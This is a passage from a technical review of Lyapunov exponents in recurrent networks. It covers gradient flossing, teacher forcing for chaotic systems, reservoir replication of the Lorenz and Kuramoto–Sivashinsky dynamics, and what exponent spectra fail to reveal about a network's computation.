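Engelken tested flossing on tasks with an adjustable delay of $d$ steps, using plain networks of 80 tanh units. In the copying task, the network receives a stream of numbers and has to output the number from $d$ steps ago. Networks without flossing couldn't learn this reliably for delays beyond 20 steps, while networks flossed before training learned it reliably at 40.

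A harder task used a stream of zeros and ones. The network had to output 1 if exactly one of the inputs from $d/2$ and $d$ steps earlier was 1. Ordinary networks did no better than chance at delays of 40 steps or more. Flossing before training extended the range, but these networks were also at chance at 70 steps. With another round of flossing after 500 epochs of training, accuracy at 70 steps was above 80 percent.

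The cost was small. In one experiment, flossing took 37 seconds and the rest of the training 28 minutes.

Several observations support the idea that flossing works by letting error signals travel further. In networks trained without flossing at a delay of 70 steps, the gradient with respect to the initial state was below $10^{-6}$ and stayed tiny. Each round of flossing temporarily raised it above $10^{-2}$, and accuracy rose above chance only after the gradient had become large. Flossing also strengthened the weaker components of the weight gradient much more than the strongest one, as expected if it reduces the condition number.

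Longer delays also required flossing more exponents. But in these tasks, a longer delay means the network must remember more values at once, so it isn't clear whether the delay or the number of values is why it needs more directions that fade slowly.

More flossing was not always better. When Engelken repeated it every 100 epochs throughout training, accuracy dropped almost to chance after each round, then recovered, but never reached 100 percent. Engelken suggests that keeping exponents near zero favours units on the steep, nearly linear part of the tanh curve, while the task requires some units on the curved part.

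### Does flossing show that the exponents are the cause?

The gradient flossing experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because Engelken changed the exponents and then observed the effect on learning. But changing the exponents requires changing the weights, which also changes many other properties of the network.

Engelken found that adjusting only the spectral radius of the weight matrix, or only the Jacobians of single steps, did not produce the same improvement as flossing. The improvement must therefore depend partly on how successive Jacobians combine, which the Lyapunov exponents measure. Flossing also helped networks that started with orthogonal weight matrices, a common remedy for vanishing gradients.

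Flossing could help learning in ways that have little to do with long-term growth rates. In most of these experiments, Engelken flossed 75 of the 80 exponents. If nearly all exponents are close to zero, the network hardly shrinks volumes in state space. The tanh function can only shrink them, so the network must either keep its units in the nearly linear range or have recurrent weights that make up for the shrinkage. Either of these could be what helps learning. A cleaner test would compare networks with the same exponents but very different weights.

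Exponents near zero are not strictly necessary for these tasks either. The delay line solves the copying task perfectly with exponents of $-\infty$. Gradient descent, however, seems to find solutions of another kind. In a third task, which combined three inputs from the same earlier step, the largest exponent of successful flossed networks followed the approximate rule

$$\lambda_1\approx-0.2\,e^{-0.03d}.$$

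This gives the successful networks an exponent of −0.06 per step at a delay of 40 steps and −0.024 at 70 steps, so a small disturbance keeps about 9 percent of its size over the 40-step delay and 18 percent over the 70-step delay. The networks that failed had much more negative exponents. An exponent of zero seems to be a useful target for preparing a network to learn, but the successful networks ended up somewhat below it.

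### Networks that have to be chaotic

A network trained to imitate a chaotic system cannot keep all its exponents at or below zero. To reproduce the Lorenz system's behaviour, for example, it must have a positive exponent, which makes gradients explode.

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If a recurrent network has a chaotic attractor, the gradient of the loss diverges as the sequence gets longer, for almost every starting state in the attractor's basin. The theorem covers plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, so gates don't prevent the divergence. Networks that settle to a stable fixed point or cycle have bounded gradients. On a quasi-periodic attractor, gradients may grow without limit or shrink toward zero, but not exponentially.

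The theorem is about very long sequences, so it doesn't rule out a chaotic network learning a task that lasts only ten steps, as Farrell's networks did.

Clipping, a common remedy for exploding gradients, scales a gradient down when it gets too large. This limits the gradient's size, but the most distant steps still dominate its direction. In experiments by Mikhaeil and colleagues, clipping gave much worse results than controlling the network's state during training, even with LSTMs.

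Their own remedy was a version of teacher forcing, which replaces the network's state with one inferred from the data. Doing this at every step would cut off all the gradients, so they did it only once every $\tau$ steps, with

$$\tau=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

the time a small error takes to double. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest exponent of the system that produced the data, which one estimates before training. For the Lorenz system it gives an interval of about 0.77 units of time. The best intervals they found by trial agreed well with this formula for the Lorenz system, a driven oscillator and weather data. The exponent is useful here in a modest way, as a guide to how far back gradients can be trusted.

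Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, developed a gentler version that applies at every step. It mixes the network's own state $z_t$ with the state $\bar z_t$ inferred from the data:

$$\tilde z_t=(1-\alpha)\,z_t+\alpha\,\bar z_t .$$

The next step starts from the mixture, so each Jacobian in the gradient is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. If the Jacobians were otherwise unchanged, this would lower every exponent by $-\log(1-\alpha)$, so an $\alpha$ of about 0.05 would cancel an exponent of 0.05 per step. The forcing stops after training, and the network can then be chaotic.

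Hess and colleagues proved that gradients stay bounded for sequences of any length if $\alpha=1-1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which any of the network's Jacobians can stretch a disturbance in one step. This formula guards against the worst case, so if $\sigma$ is 2, it gives an $\alpha$ of 0.5 even when the average growth is so slow that 0.05 would do. They found such values too cautious and used smaller ones, chosen either by trial or from an estimate of the average growth. The proof does not cover these smaller values, so the evidence for them is experimental.

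Hess and colleagues compared the two kinds of forcing on recordings of a human heart and brain, using the same network design. With generalized forcing, the network's long-run distribution of states was closer to the data for both recordings, and much closer for the brain. Its predictions 20 steps ahead were better for the heart but worse for the brain, where the error was 0.55 instead of 0.25. They care more about long-run behaviour, because nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead. They also report that other network designs, including one with tanh units, did not benefit as much from generalized forcing.

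Approximate gradients can also help. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) examines real-time recurrent learning, which carries derivatives forward as the network runs instead of tracing errors backward. On Lorenz data, training with exact derivatives failed in two of five runs with 64 units and three of five with 128. A version that kept only four terms in each sum had consistently low errors at both sizes. The paper attributes this to the omission of terms, which dampens the exponential growth of the derivatives. Five runs is a small sample, but the result fits the theorem, since exact gradients that explode are of little use for training.

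### When negative exponents are better

Some tasks call for exponents clearly below zero. A classifier, for instance, should give the same answer when its input changes slightly. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) applies this idea to networks whose state follows a learned differential equation for a fixed time. Penalising large finite-time exponents early in the computation made the classifier more robust.

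In another example, *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with 16 loops on easy problems, then tested whether more loops would help on harder ones. Their best-studied model solved 19 percent of the harder Sudoku puzzles with 16 loops and 34 percent with more loops.

The model's training penalized how far the state moved in the last loop, which encourages the model to settle on its answer. Without this penalty, the largest exponent rose from −0.06 to 0.10, and the share of harder puzzles solved fell to 3 percent. The attractor dimension reportedly rose from 0 to 8, but the researchers computed only the eight largest exponents, so the true dimension may be larger.

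If the total distance the state has yet to travel is less than its distance from the nearest state with a different answer, further loops cannot change the answer. Settling therefore protects wrong answers as well as right ones.

The experiments support this. One version of the model lacked the connections that pass information along the rows, columns and boxes of the Sudoku grid. It settled more strongly than any other version but solved none of the harder puzzles. Training the full model on additional altered copies of the puzzles did not change how it settled, but cut its success rate on harder puzzles from 34 to 5 percent.

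## Does a matching spectrum show that a network has learned a system's dynamics?

Researchers train some recurrent networks to imitate another system by having them predict its next state from recorded ones. After training, the network runs on its own, using each prediction as its next input. When the system is chaotic, researchers judge the imitation by comparing the network's Lyapunov spectrum with the system's.

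### Why forecast error is a poor test

Even a perfect copy of a chaotic system can't forecast it for long, because any error in the starting state grows. In the Lorenz system, an error of a thousandth of the attractor's width grows to the full width in about 7.6 time units. After that, the forecast is no better than a state picked at random from the attractor.

A network can also forecast well at first but have the wrong attractor. In *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017) trained two 300-unit reservoirs on Lorenz data. The reservoirs differed in the spectral radius of their recurrent weights. Both made correct short-term forecasts, but only the first later behaved like the Lorenz system. The second settled into what looked like a periodic orbit. The dimensions in the table are calculated from the exponents.

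| | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | $\lambda_3$ | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 0.91 | 0.00 | −14.6 | 2.06 |
| Reservoir with spectral radius 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −10.5 | 2.09 |
| Reservoir with spectral radius 1.45 | 0.01 | −0.1 | −9.9 | 1.1 |

Lyapunov exponents, entropy rate and attractor dimension are long-run properties, so the network's values can be compared with the system's even after the forecast has failed. They also do not change under smooth invertible changes of coordinates, so values computed from the network's internal state can be compared with those computed from physical variables.

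The attractor's dimension alone is a weak test. The first reservoir's third exponent is 28 percent too small in magnitude, but its dimension is almost right. Pathak and colleagues explain that the layers of the Lorenz attractor lie so close together that a network can reproduce its visible shape without learning how fast states contract onto it. The dimension also depends only on ratios of exponents, so a copy that runs at the wrong speed has the same dimension as the original.

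### Where the extra exponents come from

A reservoir of 300 units has 300 Lyapunov exponents, while the Lorenz system has three. When recorded Lorenz data drive a reservoir with the echo state property, each state $x$ of the Lorenz system has a corresponding reservoir state $\Phi(x)$. If $\Phi$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, these reservoir states form a distorted copy of the Lorenz attractor in the reservoir's state space.

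When an accurately trained reservoir runs on its own output, three of its exponents describe disturbances that correspond to a change in the Lorenz state. The other 297, called transverse exponents, describe how quickly the reservoir returns to its copy of the Lorenz system after a disturbance pushes it off.

Ideally, all the transverse exponents are far below −14.57, the lowest Lorenz exponent, so the reservoir's first three exponents are the ones to compare with the Lorenz exponents. If a transverse exponent is positive, the copy is unstable, and the reservoir's state leaves the copy soon after the data stop driving the reservoir.

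A weakly negative transverse exponent leaves the copy stable, but the copy's leading exponents and dimension no longer match the system's. If the exponent were −0.5, for example, the list would begin 0.906, 0, −0.5, −14.57, and the Kaplan–Yorke formula would give 3.03 instead of 2.06. Such an exponent is spurious because it belongs to the network and not to the system it imitates. Spurious exponents can be hard to recognise. The −10.5 in the table could be a badly learned contraction rate or a transverse exponent that ranks third.

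### Keeping spurious exponents out of the way

The problem is worse when the network receives only part of the system's state. In *Slow-spectrum preshaping for reservoir computing*, Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) trained 20 standard reservoirs of 300 units on only the variable $x$ of the Lorenz system. The reservoirs forecast accurately for 5.1 Lyapunov times on average, where a Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda_1$, about 1.1 units of time for this system. But the second exponent, which should be zero, was between −0.1 and 0.1 in only 3 of the 20. It was often large and positive, which suggests that a transverse exponent was positive.

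Oishi and colleagues trace this to the feedback from output to input. Feedback changes the effective recurrent weights, and in a standard reservoir it can create several slow eigenvalues, with absolute values close to or above 1. Disturbances along the corresponding eigenvectors fade slowly or grow. If there are more of these directions than the copied attractor needs, some can become unstable transverse directions.

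Their method has two parts:

- **Adding memory.** They change two eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix to $\cos(\pi/32)\pm i\sin(\pi/32)$, which have an absolute value of 1. The reservoir then retains past values of $x$, which it needs in order to make up for the missing $y$ and $z$.
- **Limiting the feedback.** They choose input weights that lie in a three-dimensional subspace that the recurrent weights map into itself. Feedback can then move only three eigenvalues, and the rest keep their fast decay.

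When Oishi and colleagues limited the feedback without adding memory, the reservoir states collapsed to a thin thread within the chosen subspace, and forecasts failed immediately.

With both parts, the average forecast in 20 trials was slightly shorter, at 4.5 Lyapunov times, but the worst one improved from 0.9 to 3.2. The second exponent was within 0.1 of zero in 16 of the 20 trials.

They then tested 600 reservoirs, using 20 random draws for each combination of six choices of slow eigenvalues and five spectral radii. The first exponent was right in almost all of them, and the second was within 0.1 of zero in 467 (78 percent), compared with only 16 of 100 for the standard design. In 396 of the 467, the third exponent was also within 3 of its true value, −14.57. About two thirds of the 600 therefore passed both tests, although a margin of 3 is generous for an exponent of that size.

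Oishi and colleagues computed these spectra from the Jacobian of the reservoir with feedback, along the states that the reservoir visited while the data were driving it. This is a good test of whether the copy is stable, but it doesn't directly measure the attractor that the reservoir reaches on its own, which could differ if the copy is unstable or the trained output is inaccurate. The driven run also covered only about 30 units of time, which is short for estimating exponents.

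The method's main advantage is reliability. Across 625 combinations of other settings, the average exceeded 4 Lyapunov times in 329 with the standard design and in 414 to 579 with the new one, depending on the slow eigenvalues. The best single result, 7.5 Lyapunov times, came from a carefully tuned standard reservoir. The new method worked well on some other chaotic systems and poorly on others, and success could depend on which variable was observed.

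### Copying a larger system from a few sensors

Systems with more unstable directions are a harder test. *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* uses the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a chaotic field on a ring. Lengthening the ring increases the number of positive exponents and the attractor dimension.

A GRU takes the last 60 measurements from 25 of the 128 points on the ring and compresses them into a short list of numbers, from which a decoder reconstructs the whole field. A reservoir then learns to advance this list by one step and runs on its own. Training the GRU and decoder requires recordings of the whole field, but forecasting requires only measurements from those 25 points.

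The reservoir's nine leading exponents closely matched the true ones on a ring of length 22, as did its twelve leading exponents on a ring of length 44. On the shorter ring, the attractor dimension was 5.252 for the reservoir and 5.235 for the equation. On the longer ring, it was 10.250 for the reservoir and 9.919 for the equation.

The match depends on a zero exponent that the researchers added to the reservoir's spectrum by hand. They followed Pathak and colleagues, who had found that a reservoir of 9,000 units matched the positive exponents of the same equation but reproduced only one of its three zero exponents. The three zeros come from three symmetries: shifting a solution in time, shifting it along the ring, and changing its average value while moving it along the ring at constant speed. The average stays constant along each trajectory, so a network trained on only one has no data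 on what happens when the average changes. This explains one missing zero, but Pathak and colleagues could not explain the other. When they changed the equation so that only the time symmetry remained, the spectra matched without any adjustment.

Adding a zero exponent raises the Kaplan–Yorke dimension by exactly 1, because it moves every negative exponent down one rank without changing the running sum. The reported dimensions appear to include the added zero, in which case the reservoirs' own dimensions were about 4.25 and 9.25.

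If the missing zero is the one for the average value, it is better to remove that zero from the true spectrum. The average stays constant in the recorded motion, so the motion doesn't use that dimension. The dimensions to compare are then 4.252 and 4.235 on the shorter ring, and 9.250 and 8.919 on the longer one. They agree as well as before, but the study doesn't establish which zero is missing.

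Forecasts lost accuracy sooner on the longer ring, but they were still better there than forecasts from a similar method that compressed the entire field at each moment, even though that method reconstructed the field about six times more accurately. The study gives no spectrum for the other method, so it doesn't show whether the better forecasts came with a better match to the system's spectrum.

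The researchers also applied their method to a two-dimensional fluid flow with quasi-periodic motion. They omitted its spectrum because it has no positive exponents, and instead compared pictures of the trajectories in three of the seven compressed variables. But the number of zero exponents would have shown whether the network had kept the quasi-periodic motion or replaced it with a simple cycle.

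### Small errors with the wrong slopes

A network can predict the next state accurately and still have the wrong Lyapunov exponents, because the exponents depend on derivatives. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 1. A training loss that measures only next-state error hardly penalises such an error in slope.

*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, 2024) demonstrates the problem with three kinds of network trained on the Lorenz system. Each learned the system's rate of change, either from the states alone or from the states and the true Jacobians. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the network's long-run distribution of states and the true one, and the combined error in the three exponents.

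| Network | Trained on | Distance between distributions | Error in exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | States | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | States and Jacobians | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Residual | States | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | States and Jacobians | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | States | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier neural operator | States and Jacobians | 1.31 | 0.05 |

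The fully connected network trained on states alone had an average error below 5 percent in the rate of change, and its largest exponent was nearly right, but its trajectories did not look like the Lorenz attractor. Someone who checked only the largest exponent would have accepted the network. The residual network trained on states alone had a fairly accurate distribution, but its exponents were badly wrong.

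In a 127-variable version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the best network trained on states alone reproduced 2 of the first 64 exponents to within 10 percent, while the best one trained with Jacobians reproduced more than half. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) likewise concludes that training on single steps leaves the chaotic instability "essentially unconstrained".

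True Jacobians are not available for a system known only from recordings. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) instead train the network so that groups of nearby recorded states spread as they do in the data. On three chaotic systems with up to 10 percent noise, this gave more accurate Jacobians than either ordinary training or a method that directly matches the long-run distribution. The distribution-matching method gave slightly better long-run statistics.

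A network can learn both a map and its Jacobian well and still have the wrong statistics and Lyapunov exponents, as Park and colleagues found for some one-dimensional maps. In their theory, an accurate network's trajectory stays close to some true trajectory of the system, but that trajectory may be atypical, such as an unstable periodic orbit inside a strange attractor.

### Training on the exponents themselves

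Researchers can also include the exponents in the training loss. Platt, Penny and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Chaos*, chose a reservoir's general settings, such as its spectral radius, by minimising

$$\epsilon_1\lVert C_{\text{data}}-C_{\text{network}}\rVert^2+\epsilon_2\,(\text{forecast error}),$$

where $C$ is a list of exponents or the attractor dimension, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the balance between the two terms. For each choice of settings, they fitted the output weights by linear regression as usual.

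Platt and colleagues tested this on a ten-variable weather model with three positive Lyapunov exponents. Including the attractor dimension raised the average length of an accurate forecast from about 2 to about 4 Lyapunov times. Including the largest exponent helped more, and adding the others brought no further improvement. They suggest that the dimension is less useful because different attractors can share it.

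The benefit of training with the true largest exponent was clearest when data were scarce. In a 20-variable model of the atmosphere, a reservoir trained without it had a largest exponent of 0.14, although the true value was about 0.01. Including the true value corrected this error and extended forecasts from a few days to several weeks. The largest exponent is also much easier to estimate from data than the full spectrum.

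If the training loss includes a Lyapunov exponent, such as the largest exponent of a reservoir, a match in that exponent shows only that the training worked. The remaining exponents, or the long-run distribution of states, can still serve as an independent test.

*Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) uses the largest Lyapunov exponent to check networks trained with a different kind of constraint. It applies the same procedure to the network and the true system, so some numerical errors should cancel. However, the procedure lets the distance between two trajectories grow from 0.01 to 10 before bringing them back together, and a separation that large may no longer grow as an infinitesimal one would.

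### What a full match leaves open

Two systems related by a smooth change of coordinates have the same Lyapunov exponents, so a network with a clearly wrong spectrum is not a faithful copy of the system. This conclusion requires ruling out numerical error, spurious exponents and zero exponents that the training data could not reveal. An error in a strongly negative exponent may be harmless in practice, as in the first Lorenz reservoir.

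A matching spectrum is necessary for a faithful copy but not sufficient. For example, the doubling map and the tent map, which sends $x$ to $2x$ below ½ and to $2-2x$ above it, both have an exponent of $\log 2$, an entropy rate of $\log 2$ and a dimension of 1, and both spread states evenly between 0 and 1. But the doubling map sends 0.6 to 0.2, while the tent map sends it to 0.8. No change of coordinates can turn one into the other, because the doubling map has one fixed point, at 0, and the tent map has two, at 0 and ⅔. A network that had learned the wrong map would pass every long-run test discussed so far but fail a single-step forecast, so short forecasts are still needed alongside the spectrum.

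An accidental match is less likely with many exponents, so the twelve on the longer ring are much stronger evidence than one would be, especially since the training loss did not include them. The researchers describe the agreement as consistent with a smooth change of coordinates, but not as proof of one.

The spectrum also describes only the attractor on which it was measured. When the parameter $r$ of the Lorenz system is between about 24.1 and 24.7, a strange attractor coexists with two stable fixed points. A network trained on data from the strange attractor could match all three of its exponents without having the fixed points. It could also have attractors that the Lorenz system lacks. Starting the network from many states can reveal them, but finding out what the real system does elsewhere requires data from its other basins.

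A good match shows that the network's behaviour becomes unpredictable at the right average rate on the attractor that the data came from. If the match includes enough exponents, the network also has the right entropy rate and attractor dimension. The rate matters in weather forecasting, for example, where a model has to estimate how quickly its own errors will grow.

A matching spectrum is much weaker evidence that the network has learned the mechanism that produced the data. In Lorenz's model, $r$ represents how strongly the fluid is heated. A reservoir trained on data from $r=28$ can have the right exponents even though none of its weights corresponds to heating, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the heating changed.

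## What do these measurements leave out about what a network computes?

A network's Lyapunov spectrum depends only on how its state changes from step to step. Its computation also depends on which inputs lead to which states, and on how a readout turns those states into answers. Two networks can therefore have the same exponents and do different things, or do the same thing with very different exponents.

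### Same spectrum, different function

Suppose a network has the update rule $x(n+1)=G(x(n),u(n))$ and the output $z(n)=w\cdot x(n)$, a weighted sum of its variables. If the output does not feed back into the network, the weights $w$ do not appear in $G$ or its Jacobian, so changing them does not change the Lyapunov exponents, the entropy rate or the attractor dimension.

A new readout can greatly change the output of the closed loop with 50 harmonics. The loop's 100 variables are the sines and cosines of $\theta, 2\theta,\dots,50\theta$, and weighted sums of these can produce any repeating waveform that averages to zero and has no harmonics above the 50th. One choice of $w$ gives a pure sine wave, and another closely approximates a square wave. In both cases, the network's largest exponent is zero and the rest are negative.

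In networks with output feedback, such as those trained with FORCE, the output weights help determine the Jacobian and therefore the exponents. But we can add a second readout for a new task without changing any exponent, as long as the feedback still comes only from the original output.

Ordinary memory networks also share the same summary numbers. The tanh unit with two stable responses, $h(n+1)=\tanh(2h(n)+u(n))$, stores one bit, which a strong enough input pulse can flip. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of three input channels occasionally carried a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. The trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs.

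Between pulses, both networks have an attractor dimension and entropy rate of 0, as would a network that stored 20 bits in about a million stable fixed points. The full spectrum doesn't show which bit the single unit holds either, because the unit's exponent is about −1.8 in both states.

Networks that produce rhythms are similar. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. Every stable cycle has dimension 1 and entropy rate 0, whatever its frequency or waveform. Even the full spectrum need not depend on the frequency. Consider a point that moves around a circle according to

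$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r-r^3,\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=\omega,$$

where $r$ is its distance from the centre. It settles at $r=1$ with exponents of 0 and −2, for every nonzero value of $\omega$.

### Same function, different spectrum

The sine-wave network with an idle chaotic half is one example of a general construction. If a second network is added alongside the first, with no connections between them and no readout from the second, the combined Jacobian has one block for each network and zeros elsewhere. The combined spectrum is therefore the two lists of exponents merged.

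For example, we could put 1,000 hard-tanh units with $g=2$ next to the unit that stores one bit. According to the formulas for large networks, the entropy rate rises from 0 to about 33 nats per step and the attractor dimension from 0 to about 360. With 10,000 extra units, both numbers are ten times as large. In both cases, the output is still exactly the same single bit.

The entropy rates of unconnected parts add up exactly, but the Kaplan–Yorke formula can overestimate their combined dimension. It doesn't here, because the memory unit's exponent of −1.8 is too negative to enter the calculation. Connecting the parts does not always fix this. *Coupled skinny baker's maps and the Kaplan–Yorke conjecture* proves this for a pair of chaotic maps in which the first influences the second but not the reverse. The formula is correct for almost all ways of connecting them if the second map contracts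 more slowly than the first, but wrong for all of them if it contracts faster. A part of a network that receives signals from the rest but sends none back has this kind of one-way connection.

Activity irrelevant to the task can also distort measures that compare networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* considers a copy of a network with large irrelevant fluctuations added in new directions. Several standard similarity scores between the original and the copy fall almost to zero, although the copy still contains the original solution. A linear map can recover the original activity perfectly from the copy. When training networks to find new solutions, the researchers therefore penalised how well a new network's activity could linearly predict an existing network's activity. Otherwise, a new network could have avoided the penalty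 by adding irrelevant activity.

### Disturbances that grow before they shrink

Lyapunov exponents are averages over infinite time, so they can miss large effects that last only a few steps. Suppose a network has the same Jacobian at every step:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its exponents are $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$ and $\log 0.4\approx-0.92$, so every disturbance eventually dies away. But a disturbance of size 1 in the second variable becomes one of size 10 in the first variable after a single step. After $k$ steps its size in the first variable is

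$$100\,(0.5^k-0.4^k),$$

which gives 10, 9, 6.1, 3.7, 2.1 and 1.2 for the first six steps. Only at the seventh step is the disturbance smaller than it was at the start.

The growth occurs because the eigenvectors, $(1,0)$ and $(-100,1)$, are nearly parallel. The disturbance $(0,1)$ is the sum of $(100,0)$ and $(-100,1)$, which almost cancel at first but soon stop cancelling because they shrink at different rates. Replacing the 10 in the matrix with 1,000 would make the first step amplify the disturbance a thousandfold without changing either exponent.

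This growth need not be visible in the network's activity. If the second variable starts at zero, it stays at zero, so the connection of strength 10 has no effect and the network follows the same path as one without that connection. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) uses a pair of networks like this to show that activity and eigenvalues together do not determine which parts of a network can influence which others.

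Stable networks can use temporary growth to process information. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, distinguish two classes of linear networks. In one, every input produces a weak response that fades. In the other, certain inputs produce strongly amplified responses that move the network into states perpendicular to its starting state. They built simple networks that reliably carry a chosen input to a chosen output state. A readout tuned to that output state could detect the input before the network returns to rest.

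It is less clear how common transient amplification is in the brain. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) cites an estimate that only 9 percent of eigendirections lead to it. If the brain relies on transient amplification, some mechanism must either select those directions or tune the connections.

### Several attractors in one network

In the three-bit network, the Lyapunov spectrum at one fixed point does not show that there are seven others. Even all eight spectra together do not show which input pulses move the network from one state to another, and these transitions are what make it work as a memory device.

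The same network can also be stable on some trajectories and chaotic on others. Laje and Buonomano (2012) trained initially chaotic random networks to produce complex patterns that withstand noise, and the trained networks had both "transiently stable and chaotic trajectories". If a network becomes chaotic again after a trained pattern ends, its long-run exponent is positive even though it is stable during the task.

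### Stable chaos

Lyapunov exponents describe the effects of infinitesimal disturbances, but in some networks of spiking neurons the smallest realistic disturbance has the opposite effect. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated large random networks of inhibitory neurons. In their model, a neuron's voltage rises to a threshold, then the neuron spikes and its voltage resets. Each spike lowers the voltage of the neurons that receive it.

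In a network studied by Monteforte and Wolf, all the Lyapunov exponents were negative except the zero exponent for shifts along the trajectory. But when they suppressed a single spike, the network's state diverged exponentially from its original path, at a rate of about $0.9K\bar\nu$, where $K$ is the number of connections each neuron receives and $\bar\nu$ is the average firing rate. With 1,000 connections and 10 spikes per second, the separation grew by a factor of $e$ roughly every 0.1 milliseconds. An infinitesimal disturbance, which is what the exponents measure, would fade over about 10 milliseconds. This combination is called stable chaos.

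To find the boundary between the two behaviours, they disturbed the network by different amounts $\varepsilon$ in random directions. The probability that the trajectories separated was

$$P(\varepsilon)=1-e^{-\varepsilon/\varepsilon_{\text{ft}}}.$$

We can picture each stable trajectory as running inside a narrow "flux tube" with a typical radius of $\varepsilon_{\text{ft}}$. States inside the tube converge, but neighbouring tubes separate exponentially. The radius is proportional to $1/(\sqrt{KN}\,\bar\nu)$, where $N$ is the number of neurons, $K$ is the average number of connections each neuron receives, and $\bar\nu$ is the average firing rate. If $K$ and $\bar\nu$ stay fixed, a network with 100 times as many neurons has tubes a tenth as wide. In an infinitely large network, even an arbitrarily weak disturbance would make the trajectories separate. But a Lyapunov exponent is defined by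 letting the disturbance shrink to zero while the network size stays fixed, so by this measure the network is stable at every finite size.

Stable chaos does not depend on that one neuron model. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) uses a model in which the abruptness of spike onset is adjustable. In this model, flux tubes exist when the onset is abrupt enough, narrow as it becomes more gradual, and vanish at a critical value.

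The missing spike's effect on the computation depends on whether the rest of the brain uses average firing rates or precise spike times. Monteforte and Wolf found that the network made up for it with about one extra spike, so the rates hardly changed. A readout of precise spike times, however, would soon receive completely different input.

### Are these examples too contrived?

One could object that nobody trains a network alongside a chaotic one that plays no part in the task. If training reliably produces simple solutions without unnecessary activity, we may be able to infer a lot about a trained network's task from its Lyapunov spectrum.

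Some evidence supports this. *Discovering alternative solutions* trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten random starts at each of four initial coupling strengths. On a task that required adding up one of two signals, every network learned the same kind of solution. A linear function of any one network's activity predicted the activity of the others almost perfectly.

However, the objection applies only to the idle subnetwork. The networks that store three bits or produce 51 sine waves are ordinary trained networks, and knowing their dimension and entropy rate is still not enough to tell what they do.

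The simple solutions also come partly from the training method, not just the task. One network, trained with a penalty for similarity to an ordinary three-bit network, stored the three bits without a stable fixed point for any of the eight combinations. Its activity kept oscillating, and its outputs were slightly less accurate. The paper describes such oscillations as quasi-periodic, and lasting quasi-periodic motion would have a dimension of at least 2, compared with 0 for a fixed point. Similarly, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* found more variation between networks where the task left more freedom. When the task allowed a wide band of frequencies, networks could settle on different ones.

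Training also does not necessarily remove chaos that has no effect on the output. If a group of units has no path to the output, changing its weights does not affect the error, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. A penalty on large weights would gradually suppress the group's chaos, but without one the chaos would persist. Such isolated groups are unlikely in a densely connected network, though.

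Hazelden tested this more directly in a network of 256 units trained on 15 tasks. Earlier work had shown which parts of the tasks use the same internal mechanisms, and Hazelden checked how well different measurements recovered these relationships. In the table, a score of 1 means that every related pair of parts ranks above every unrelated pair, and a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Measurement | Score |
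|---|---|
| Local gain spectrum (how strongly disturbances grow or shrink) | 0.785 |
| Covariance of the activity | 0.852 |
| Map of which disturbances affect which later states | 0.920 |
| Variance of each unit's activity by task | 0.941 |

The gain spectrum had the worst score. Part of each score may come from timing alone, because the map still scored 0.812 after Hazelden shuffled the task labels within each period of a trial.

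This network can have almost identical gain spectra on two tasks even though the directions in which it responds to disturbances differ substantially. In one task, it must respond when two stimuli belong to the same category, and in the other, when they belong to different categories. These spectra consist of finite-time gains rather than Lyapunov exponents, but both come from products of the same Jacobians.

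Two further experiments would help settle how much these measurements reveal about what a network computes. Researchers could train many networks on many tasks, compute their full spectra, and test whether a classifier can use the spectra to identify the tasks of networks whose designs and initial settings were absent from its training data. They could also silence the units that carry a trained network's positive exponents. If the output stayed the same, the chaos would be irrelevant to the task, even if the attractor's dimension were large.

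### Finite-time exponents

Finite-time exponents, which revealed the transient chaos in looped models, follow the usual definition without the limit:

$$\lambda_i(t,x_0)=\frac{\log\sigma_i(t,x_0)}{t}.$$

The result depends on the starting state $x_0$ and on the length of the period $t$. For the matrix $M$ above, the largest finite-time exponent is:

| Steps | Largest amplification | Largest finite-time exponent |
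|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.087 | −0.24 |
| 100 | $8\times10^{-29}$ | −0.65 |
| Infinite | 0 | −0.69 |

In a task that lasted two steps, the value of 1.10 would be more relevant than the limit of −0.69.

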